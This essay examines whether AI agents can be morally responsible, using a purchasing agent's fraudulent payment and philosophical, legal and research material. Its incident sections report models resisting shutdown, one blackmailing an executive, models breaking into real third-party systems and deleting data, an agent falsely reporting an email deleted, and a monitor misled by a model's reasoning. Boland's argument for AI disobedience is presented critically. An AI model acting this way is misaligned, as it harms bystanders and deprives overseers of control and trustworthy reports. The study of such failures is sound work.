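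Battaglia argues that such systems cannot be responsible, whatever they come to be able to do, because machines are fundamentally incapable of the relations in which people make moral demands on one another and answer them. She draws on Stephen Darwall, for whom obligations arise from demands between people who recognise one another's standing, and on Robert Brandom, for whom to assert something is to accept an obligation to justify it. Both give good grounds for doubting that today's agents take part in such relations, but neither supplies the premise that nothing artificial ever could, which Battaglia's conclusion requires.

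Keshet's conclusion covers only systems that generate output by predicting tokens, so a different architecture would need a new argument. Fenoglio rules out inferring standing from capability but leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system a place in the practice. Erskine states conditions and reports that nothing meets them yet.

An intermediate conclusion, between the weak one and the strong one, has decent support: today's agents are not responsible for their conduct. They have no lasting point of view from which to own a decision, they answer for their conduct only in the sense that they produce text about it, and the sanctions imposed on them fall on someone else. Insufficient responsiveness to reasons is a weaker ground for excluding them, because agents have improved most in this respect and Keshet's argument is weakest here.

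The weak conclusion already helps with the company's dispute over its 100,000 dollars. A software firm that says "the agent did it on its own" has described the level of autonomy it sold, but has given no reason to blame the agent, let alone to blame it instead of the firm. The weak conclusion does not address functional accounts of moral agency, which try to base machine responsibility instead on a system's ability to understand and use moral considerations.

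## Arguments for holding the AI system itself responsible

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) argues that some software is a moral agent, even though blaming it would be ridiculous. The paper separates what brought about a good or bad outcome from whether it deserves praise or blame. It calls an agent "accountable" if it was the source of the outcome, and "responsible" only if it also had the right kind of intentions. This is a weaker sense of accountability than the one that requires someone to explain what happened, repair the harm or bear sanctions.

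Earthquakes also cause great harm, so Floridi and Sanders need criteria that exclude them. They require an agent to be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). The purchasing agent arguably meets all three criteria, because it answers emails, moves from step to step without receiving a message, and will treat the next quote differently if it keeps notes on suppliers.

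Floridi and Sanders count an agent of this kind as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two carers in a hospital, H and W, seen only through a camera. Both take readings, adjust the treatment and revise procedures that failed before. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is a machine, but the camera doesn't show which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that anyone who counts the human as a moral agent should count the machine as one.

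The camera's view is an example of what they call a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer has chosen to record. They illustrate the idea with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes and coloured beads. Each box stands for a position in noughts and crosses, and a bead drawn at random from it gives the next move. After each game the operator adds beads for moves that led to a win or a draw and removes beads for moves that led to a loss. An observer who watches only the games sees a player that learns, but one who can see inside the boxes sees a fixed rule for moving beads, so the machine no longer seems adaptive.

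This causes a difficulty in the case of the purchasing agent. The manager sees emails and payments, so at her level it is an agent. An engineer with the model's weights, the notes file and the harness code sees a fixed procedure for turning text into more text. The machine is then an accountable source only until somebody understands it well enough. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some levels suit a given purpose better than others, and that a complete enough description of the manager's brain would make her adaptability disappear too. That reply is fair, but the choice of level then needs a justification, and being unable to see inside the machine is a poor one if the software firm could open the logs.

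They use search-and-rescue dogs to defend the distinction between being the source of an action and being to blame for it. A dog that finds a missing walker has done something good, and people praise it, even though it was a game for the dog. People can also judge an agent's performance by a numerical standard, such as a limit they choose on the share of messages an email filter wrongly blocks. The company could set a similar limit on payments to unvetted suppliers, and modify, isolate or delete an agent that exceeded it.

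According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Deborah Johnson objected that calling artefacts moral agents draws attention away from the people who build and use them. Doing so also leaves open who should deal with a malfunctioning agent and make amends for the harm. Floridi and Sanders could answer that naming the agent as a source of the harm doesn't stop anyone from investigating the software firm. But they also presented it as an advantage that people would be "less likely to assign responsibility at any cost" to a human being, which would free the development of artificial agents, so Johnson's worry seems justified. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, considers whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible, a question they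 had not explored deeply.

Their position also requires very little of the agent. They compare re-engineering harmful software to raising a river's banks after a flood, which nobody regards as punishing the river. In this sense, the company would hold the purchasing agent accountable by changing its settings, which the company would have done anyway.

### The comparison with corporations

In 1987 a ferry called the Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but no individual bore a degree of legal responsibility that seemed adequate. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* uses this case, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, to argue that a company can itself be responsible, in addition to the people in it. If he is correct, some responsible agents are already not human.

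List first argues that talk of what a company "wants" is more than shorthand for what its managers want. He points out that economists and political scientists attribute goals and beliefs to firms and states because they can't otherwise explain what these organisations do. We normally accept that something is real if our best theories need it, as with gravity. List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that encode its goals, and a capacity to act on both. He thinks sophisticated AI systems can meet this description too, and suggests that companies are AI systems whose hardware is people.

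Intentional agency isn't enough for responsibility, since many animals have it and we don't hold them responsible. Nor is it enough that we would otherwise have no one to blame. A hurricane may do enormous damage for which hardly any human is responsible, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. List proposes three conditions for being fit to be held responsible, which the purchasing agent meets to different degrees.

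| List's condition | How a company can meet it | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency: can judge its options right or wrong and respond appropriately | Compliance departments and ethics committees | Readily writes such judgments; only testing would show whether they change what it pays for |
| Knowledge: has the information it needs for that judgment, or reasonable access to it | Staff, records and outside advisers | Could search the web and write to the supplier, but may have had no way to verify the answers |
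| Control: can choose between its options | Boards and managers decide | Could pay, wait or ask, within its permissions |

List wrote before companies gave language models bank accounts, and he thought existing systems fell well short of moral agency. Today's agents are a good deal closer, and a carefully tested one may well soon meet all three conditions as he words them. But the conditions don't require a lasting point of view or something to lose, the two things the purchasing agent most obviously lacks. Companies have records that outlast their staff and assets a court can seize. A company can therefore be a better candidate for responsibility than an AI agent even if both satisfy List's conditions equally well.

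Another difference is that companies have people inside them. Pettit calls well-organised companies "conversable", meaning that we can challenge what they do with moral reasons and get reasons back. When a bereaved family writes to a ferry company, a person reads the letter and may be ashamed. A referee for List's paper suggested that companies might respond to reasons only because their members do, in which case an AI system has no members to give it that ability. List replies that different mechanisms can produce conversability, and an AI system would just need a different one. This counters the claim that a conversable machine is impossible, but it also weakens the parallel, because companies are no longer an existing example of responsibility without human understanding.

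List also considers the opposite objection, that responsibility for an AI system always lies with the humans behind it. He compares the system to an adult, whose parents shaped them but don't normally answer for what they do. In his view, people are responsible for an AI system's actions only so far as they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it. The comparison gives the software firm only limited support, because parents stop answering for their children when the children become able to answer for themselves, and it is disputed whether the purchasing agent can do that.

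His practical proposal is more cautious than his theory. Regulators would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representative, was fit to be held responsible, perhaps with assets or insurance behind it. Where holding the machine responsible is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault. He also discusses an "ethical black box", which would record an AI system's inputs and internal state as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. Under these rules, someone would have to accept responsibility for the purchasing agent before it made any payments.

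### A formal definition

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, asks for much less than List. He wants a definition that people can apply to present systems and that the systems can use when choosing what to do. An agent that performs an action *a* is responsible for an outcome *o* if it meets two conditions:

1. **Causal condition:** *a* caused *o*.
2. **Epistemic condition:** there was an alternative action *b* for which, by the agent's own estimates before it acted, either
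   - P(*o* if *a*) > P(*o* if *b*), or
   - P(*o* if *a*) = P(*o* if *b*), and P(*a* causes *o*) > P(*b* causes *o*).

Roughly, an action counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, either directly or through a chain of steps, and if there was an alternative that would not have produced the outcome by the same route. By this test, the payment was a cause of the company's loss. The payment and the fraudster's plan to keep the money were together sufficient for the loss, but the plan alone wasn't. If the agent had stayed with the old supplier, the money would not have reached the fraudster.

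This test doesn't require that the agent could have prevented the outcome. In one of Beckers's examples, two snipers hit the same victim in the heart at the same moment. Each caused the death, although the other's shot alone would have killed the victim.

To illustrate the epistemic condition, suppose the agent estimated a 3% chance of losing the money if it paid the new supplier, 0.5% if it asked the manager first (the fraudster might fool her too) and zero if it stayed with the old supplier. It then believed that another action would have made the loss less likely, so it is responsible by this definition.

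Under Beckers's definition, "someone else would have done it" is no defence, because the definition compares the agent's chances of causing the outcome, not the chances of the outcome occurring. Suppose the agent was certain that, if it held back, another of the company's agents would pay the same fraudster in the morning. Holding back would not make the loss less likely, but it would make this agent less likely to be the cause.

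He gives priority to the chance of the outcome because an agent could otherwise reduce its responsibility by making things worse. In his example, an assassin can flip a switch that raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%. Because of the bomb's wiring, flipping the switch also lowers the chance that the assassin's own choice will be a cause, from 60% to 40%. Under a rule that considered only the chance of being a cause, the assassin should flip it.

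Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, *d*, by comparing the action with the best alternative. This is the action *b* that makes the outcome least likely and, if several tie, is least likely to cause it:

d = [P(*o* if *a*) − P(*o* if *b*)] + α × [P(*a* causes *o*) − P(*b* causes *o*)]

The weight α sets how much being the cause matters, and the second bracket counts as zero if it is negative. With α at 0.5 and the old supplier as the best alternative, the purchasing agent scores 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.03, or 0.045. If warning signs had raised its estimate of the probability of fraud to 40%, it would score 0.6.

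Because these are the agent's own estimates, a model gullible enough to give fraud no chance at all would score zero, however careless its training had made it. Beckers introduces the epistemic condition with the idea that the agent should have been able to foresee the harm, but his formula depends only on what it did foresee. Using the estimate that a competent buyer would have made could fix this. It is also unclear where to find a language model's estimate, since the percentage it writes when asked may have little to do with why it paid.

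Beckers assumes, without arguing for it, that an AI system meets the third condition, control, whenever its program is running correctly. Keshet and Battaglia would object that this assumes most of what they deny. Beckers acknowledges the assumption, and he uses "responsibility" to mean something weaker than blame, which would also depend on how bad the outcome was and what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it. His definition also doesn't divide a fixed amount of responsibility between the agent and the manager. Her instruction contributed to the loss through the agent, so she is responsible as well if she believed that forbidding new suppliers would have made fraud less likely.

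The definition is more convincing as a guide for the agent's choices than as a way to judge the agent. Beckers suggests that a system could try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. An agent with only that goal would never try a new supplier, so the system would also have to weigh *d* against the savings. It would still have a reason to ask the manager before paying, and nobody would need to decide whether it could deserve blame.

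### Responsibility instead of obedience

An agent that tries to avoid causing harm will sometimes have a reason to refuse an order. Boland (2025), in *Moral Responsibility or Obedience*, argues that developers are wrong to treat obedience as a stand-in for ethical conduct. Nobody can write instructions for every situation an agent with wide discretion will meet. If the manager told the purchasing agent to pay a supplier and the agent then found evidence of forced labour, an obedient agent would still pay. Boland compares such agents to doctors, soldiers and civil servants, whom we don't consider safe if they merely obey. He also cites the Nuremberg principle that superior orders don't excuse someone who had a moral choice.

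Boland's evidence that AI systems are ready for this comes from two safety tests reported in 2025. In one, by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model resisted a shutdown in 7 of 100 runs while working through a set of maths problems. In the other, Anthropic gave a Claude model access to a fictional company's email and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model learned that an executive planned to switch it off that afternoon and that he was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him. Boland considers such behaviour an early sign of ethical reasoning, because the Claude model weighed its mission against the shutdown.

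That is hard to accept, because the purchasing agent also weighs its goal against obstacles, and blackmailing a man to protect an assignment is weak evidence of a conscience. Boland objects that Anthropic's scenarios were caricatures of moral dilemmas. He may be right, but then the scenarios are weak evidence for moral reasoning too.

The comparison with professionals is better, but it relies on more than their good training. A surgeon who defies hospital policy can lose their licence, and colleagues will review the decision. We allow surgeons discretion partly because they answer for how they use it. Boland also says little about the difference between refusing and taking over. An agent that declines to pay and leaves a note for the manager needs much less trust than one that cancels the manager's order and signs with another supplier. His best reply is medical triage. When there are more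 casualties than beds, doing nothing also harms someone, so there is no neutral way to refuse, but this is rarely true of buying parts.

Boland grants that ultimate responsibility may lie with vendors or users. The responsibility he wants from AI systems is closer to the conscientiousness parents look for in a babysitter than to being answerable for damage.

Developers already try to train something like this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic prefers "genuine care and ethical motivation" to a long list of rules. In most cases, it wants Claude to understand its situation thoroughly enough to "construct any rules we might come up with itself". This is a little like Kant's self-government, but a model could work out every rule its developer would have written without reflectively endorsing any of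 them.

The constitution also contains a few firm prohibitions. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining human oversight, on the grounds that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. To Boland this would probably look like obedience again. It is also a good answer to him, since a developer who can't reliably tell a model's good judgment from its bad judgment has every reason to keep the power to overrule it. (The constitution's lead authors, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, credit "several Claude models" among the other authors. If there is a mistake in it, people will presumably take it up with the humans.)

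OpenAI relies more on instructions. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer kind of answer. But it warns that "the assistant might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions." OpenAI also wants models to limit the impact of their errors by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds.

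OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that where instructions have gaps, as the manager's did, an agent should "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Paying 100,000 dollars to a stranger is a large side effect, so a model that had learned to follow this guidance well would presumably have asked first.

These passages concern how a model should act, not who is responsible when it acts badly. Trainers teach guide dogs to act responsibly, for example by disobeying an order to step into traffic, but nobody would hold a dog responsible for an accident. Similarly, a developer might train the purchasing agent to check its work and report "I paid the wrong supplier, and I should have asked". The report would help the company and give it a reason to prefer that agent to one that hid its mistakes, but the company would still have to seek repayment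 from someone other than the agent.

### Legal persons and who pays

A legal system can give duties to something without deciding whether it has a mind. A university can own buildings, sign contracts and appear in court because it couldn't do its work otherwise. List calls such rights derivative because they don't depend on the university mattering in itself. He would give them to an AI system only if that served the interests of those who do matter in themselves, chiefly human beings, and he suspects it wouldn't while AI systems have limited autonomy.

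In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Supporters thought that robots could then carry their own insurance. The roboticist Noel Sharkey replied that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. The Parliament dropped the idea in a 2020 resolution on liability, which states that AI systems have no legal personality.

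More recent proposals break personhood into parts. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues treat it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart and assign as needed. A legislature could then let people sue the purchasing agent and require it to hold a reserve fund, without giving it free speech or a right to keep running. Maritime law already lets a creditor bring a similar claim against a ship itself and have a court detain it in port, which is useful when the owner is abroad or unknown.

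In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should impose duties on AI agents even if the agents have no rights and are not legal persons, and that developers should design agents to obey those duties. The purchasing agent would then have a duty not to pay bribes, and would refuse if the manager told it to pay one.

Even if an AI agent can't suffer for breaching a duty, the duty would provide a standard for its conduct that courts could use to hold someone else liable. Another comment from a referee, which List prints in a footnote, explains how. Negligence law measures conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, and an agent's conduct could fall short of that regardless of what, if anything, was going on inside it. The business that deployed the agent for its own purposes would then be liable, much as an employer is for an employee.

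Some American states have moved to rule out personhood for AI systems. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognise AI systems, plants, animals or bodies of water as legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood.

The main argument for such bans is that artificial legal persons could shield the people behind them from liability, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017. Suppose the law made the purchasing agent a person and the software firm gave it 5,000 dollars of its own. If the agent alone were liable for the fraud, the company would recover at most 5,000 of the 100,000 dollars it lost. The firm would keep its profits and could start a new agent the next day. Punishing the old agent would achieve nothing, because its replacement could run on the same model.

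List answers that a robot's legal personhood need not excuse its makers or owners, just as a company's legal personhood doesn't excuse directors for what they did themselves. He's right, since a legislature could make both the agent and the software firm liable. But companies are an uncomfortable precedent, because one of the main reasons for setting one up is to protect shareholders from its debts, and software firms would ask for the same protection.

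Compulsory insurance could solve the payment problem without creating a new legal person. Most countries require drivers to insure their cars, and crash victims can collect without the car having legal standing. The case for a limited legal status is stronger where no owner can be found, for instance if an agent holds cryptocurrency and nobody knows who started it. A claimant would then need something to sue and assets to freeze, as with the ship. For an agent like the purchasing agent, which a known firm sells to a known customer, personhood seems to add little except a way for the firm or the customer to avoid liability.

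Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, calls this danger "responsibility laundering" in his March 2026 essay for Undark. Granting AI systems even limited personhood would help people blame the bot for what they did. Air Canada tried a version of this when it described its chatbot as a separate legal entity. Schiavi wants every agent to have a publicly named human who authorised its limits, can switch it off and remains answerable even if it exceeds those limits. For the purchasing agent, this person would be answerable for the fraud even if nobody had thought about new suppliers. Blaming them might be harsh, but making them answerable is a reasonable condition of the job because they accept it before the agent starts work.

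His main example shows that people can launder responsibility even when the law does not treat AI systems as persons. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent then researched him and published an article on its blog attacking him. The person who ran the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. The agent had no legal personality that could shield its owner, so a ban on AI personhood would not have helped Shambaugh, who needed the owner's name.

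## What agents' conduct shows about their judgment

An agent can be very good at finishing tasks and still be a poor judge of whether, or how, to do them. People who argue for deferring to agents overlook this when they treat success at long, difficult tasks as proof of judgment. In June 2026, before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5, METR tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first.

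The purchasing agent also did its job without showing judgment. Overnight, it found cheaper parts, signed a contract and paid. It should have considered whether the saving justified sending 100,000 dollars to an unknown supplier, and whether the order could wait until morning.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation in a broad sense, and Smith thought computers could become extraordinarily good at it. Judgment, for him, is deliberation that is accountable to the world. People with judgment know that their picture of a situation may be wrong, care whether it is, and abandon it when the facts contradict it. Smith adopted the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn.

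It is hard to test whether a machine cares, but much easier to test whether it abandons a mistaken view when the evidence contradicts it, and whether it then changes, questions or stops its task. A system could pass that test without caring about anything, so passing would not meet Smith's standard for judgment, but failing would count against the system by his standard and by any weaker one.

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model may give the right answer by imitating its training text, which they call the facsimile problem, so they recommend tests designed to catch imitation as well as tests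 that look for competence directly.

Suppose the purchasing agent refuses to buy from a factory that uses forced labour. That refusal alone doesn't show whether the agent responded to the factory's use of forced labour or only to the words "forced labour". A tester can check by giving the agent a second factory, whose website describes its inspections against forced labour. If the agent reacts only to the words, it will turn down this factory too.

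### Four models that left their tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. It also didn't specify in any prompt which systems were in bounds. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

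Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the worst run, it copied user data and deleted an account. An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule, searched for it, and broke into an unrelated system. It later recognised a real company's name, said the company was out of scope, and stopped.

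The fourth model, an early version of Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, and in between it broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This makes the incidents useful evidence about judgment in particular, because the models were pursuing the tasks people had given them but misjudged how far to go.

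### Replaying the decision

To find out what had driven these actions, Anthropic's researchers cut the record of a run at a chosen point, changed some of the evidence in it, and had the model continue from there many times, which can't be done with a person. In the longer reruns, another model simulated the responses of the outside computers. A grading model then recorded whether the original model still took the harmful action. If changing one piece of evidence changes how often the model takes the action, that evidence was influencing it.

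| Model | Change to the record | Reruns that carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system was real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, mostly only reading data |
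| Opus 4.7 | A message from the user forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | A made-up name in place of the real company's | 100% |
| Research model | A statement, in its own reasoning, that the situation was real | 0% |

The percentages can be compared only within a model, because the reruns differed in length and in what counted as continuing.

For Mythos 5, the rows in the table start just before it committed to publishing the package. The signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but did not change its actions. In one rerun it wrote that it was looking at the real thing or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". Even after the outright statement, it searched for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

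The model could recognise evidence that the system was real. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly recognised about 1% of them as such signs. Early on, it had written that publishing the package would be a real attack and "not okay" if the internet were real, but it then persuaded itself that the internet was not real. It had the information it needed to correct its view of the situation and did not do so, which is close to what Smith means by a lack of judgment.

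Part of the explanation seems to be that the model tends to continue what it is already doing. The researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. When the message came last in its input, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns followed the message, it stopped 40% of the time. Someone who gives an agent a rule at the start of a 30-hour run probably has more reason to worry about this drop than about any single harmful action.

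Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It accepted that the company was real, so more proof of that changed nothing, but it assumed that it had permission because it could reach the company from the exercise. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said that it was in 75% of answers. When they asked who had given the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The model responded to the right kind of reason when someone raised it, but its own reasoning raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

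The research model's stop looked the most like good judgment, and in July Anthropic presented it as an encouraging sign. The reruns weaken that reading, because when they started from the point where the model had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. Anthropic points out that the model could still be likely to stop eventually if each decision were fairly independent of the last. Across twenty independent stretches of ten actions, a 5.5% chance in each would give about a 68% chance of stopping at least once. If the decisions were closely correlated, the model might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is nearer the truth.

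The evidence still affected this model's behavior, since the model never stopped when the researchers substituted a made-up company. The right consideration had some influence, but too little to rely on.

### Good answers and bad actions

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

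*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compares what the model did in that situation with what it said about it. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary to avoid running out of context. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 would have read just before the attack, adding facts showing that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

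After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. After 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in three of 25 samples.

This gap is the best evidence so far for distinguishing moral performance from moral competence. Mythos 5 would have done well on an evaluation that consisted only of questions. Yet six of the seven models compared, including Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in conditions where they said attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in just three models, all Anthropic's.

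The models' written reasoning during the attacks was also poor. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit thought about harm. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had simply been bad at inference, some of its errors should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

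Written reasons of this sort can also mislead other systems. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behaviour, on the run in which Mythos 5 published the package. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the actions and their results.

### How often it happens

A handful of incidents can't establish how common such behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated versions of them, including an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving someone or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

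Anthropic rightly advises caution about these rates. An automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised them. Nobody knows how often an impossible task with unclear permissions comes up in ordinary use. Whenever the models did serious harm, they had also stated that the situation was fake in some way, which was true.

A model that misbehaves in a simulation it has correctly detected hasn't hurt anyone. But Mythos 5 also concluded that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet, so its judgement on this is a poor safeguard against harm. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that it is in a simulation.

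The problem also occurs outside security exercises. In simulated programming and data work that a model couldn't finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, did so in 70%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. More capable models therefore don't always behave worse, and a model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### From "operational failure" to "recklessness"

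Anthropic's view of the incidents changed over six weeks. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic said the models had acted on a false belief that was arguably reasonable, because the prompt had told them there was no internet access. It described its approach as a blameless postmortem, an engineering practice in which a team looks for the causes of a failure without trying to punish anyone.

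By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave both kinds of cause, the company's failed operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, after the reruns, Anthropic described the models' faults as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It also admitted that in July it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. That was the main error in the July account, and anyone who reads an agent's explanation of itself can make the same one.

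In the ordinary sense, a reckless driver knows that there is a serious risk and takes it anyway. Anthropic defines recklessness in a model as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm, which doesn't require the model to know about the risk.

The evidence that Mythos 5 registered the risk is suggestive at best. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. Mythos 5's reasoning had referred to the environment as simulated at 234 points, and at 44 of these the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. But the tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

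There is a good case for the thin sense of the word, even though people had misconfigured the test. Anthropic gave other models the record of Mythos 5's run up to the point where it committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of reruns, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did so every time. The misconfiguration was the same for all of them, so it can't explain the difference. An engineer can call a bridge weak even if the lorry that broke it was over the limit. (Opus 5 did much worse at the equivalent point in the research model's run, where it almost never held back, so the comparison doesn't support a general ranking.)

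Calling a model "reckless" does seem to blame it, though, whereas calling a bridge "weak" doesn't blame the bridge. The September wording is a better diagnosis of what went wrong inside the system than the July wording, but today's agents still lack things they would need to be candidates for blame, such as a lasting point of view from which to own a decision.

People's decisions also shaped the models' conduct. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other did not do these exercises and was penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning,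 where lower is better, a version with more such training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic describes the human contributions as a misunderstanding, a misconfiguration and a mistake, and the models' conduct as reckless.

Outside observers assign more of the responsibility to the testers. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in that summer's incidents at several organisations was a lack of monitoring. AISI said that its own design choices had enabled its incident "to some degree", The Record reported. A configuration error had left its tasks with no apparent solution, according to Cyber Daily, and AISI had not told the models to avoid manipulating people because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. This assumption is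 understandable, and the purchasing manager made the same one when she said nothing about new suppliers.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and AISI is sharing its own transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings from either investigation. Its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concerns a different document and relied solely on what Anthropic had written in it.

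### Agents that don't hand over

The Claude incidents happened in exercises where the models were told to attack something. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied more everyday work. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines, and 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Each agent's owner was the person who had configured it and could change its permissions.

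A researcher who did not own the agent Ash told it a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. Later she asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and offered to reset its whole email setup. She agreed, and agreed again when Ash asked her to confirm. The reset cut Ash off from its email, and its owner had to reinstall the software. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, although Ash had reported it deleted.

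Ash checked before doing something drastic, but only with the person who wanted it done. The owner, whose email was involved, found out afterwards. Shapira and colleagues say such agents lack a stakeholder model, a consistent representation of whom they serve, who else their actions affect, and what they owe to each. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or most recently. Another agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in its owner's email, but forwarded the entire email, including the number, when the stranger asked for that instead.

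They also find that the agents lack the self-model they would need to recognise when a task is beyond them. They use Mirsky's scale of autonomy, which runs from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). An agent at level 2 carries out well-defined sub-tasks. An agent at level 3 can also recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person before something goes wrong. They place the agents' understanding at level 2 but their actions, which included installing software and rewriting their own instructions, at level 4.

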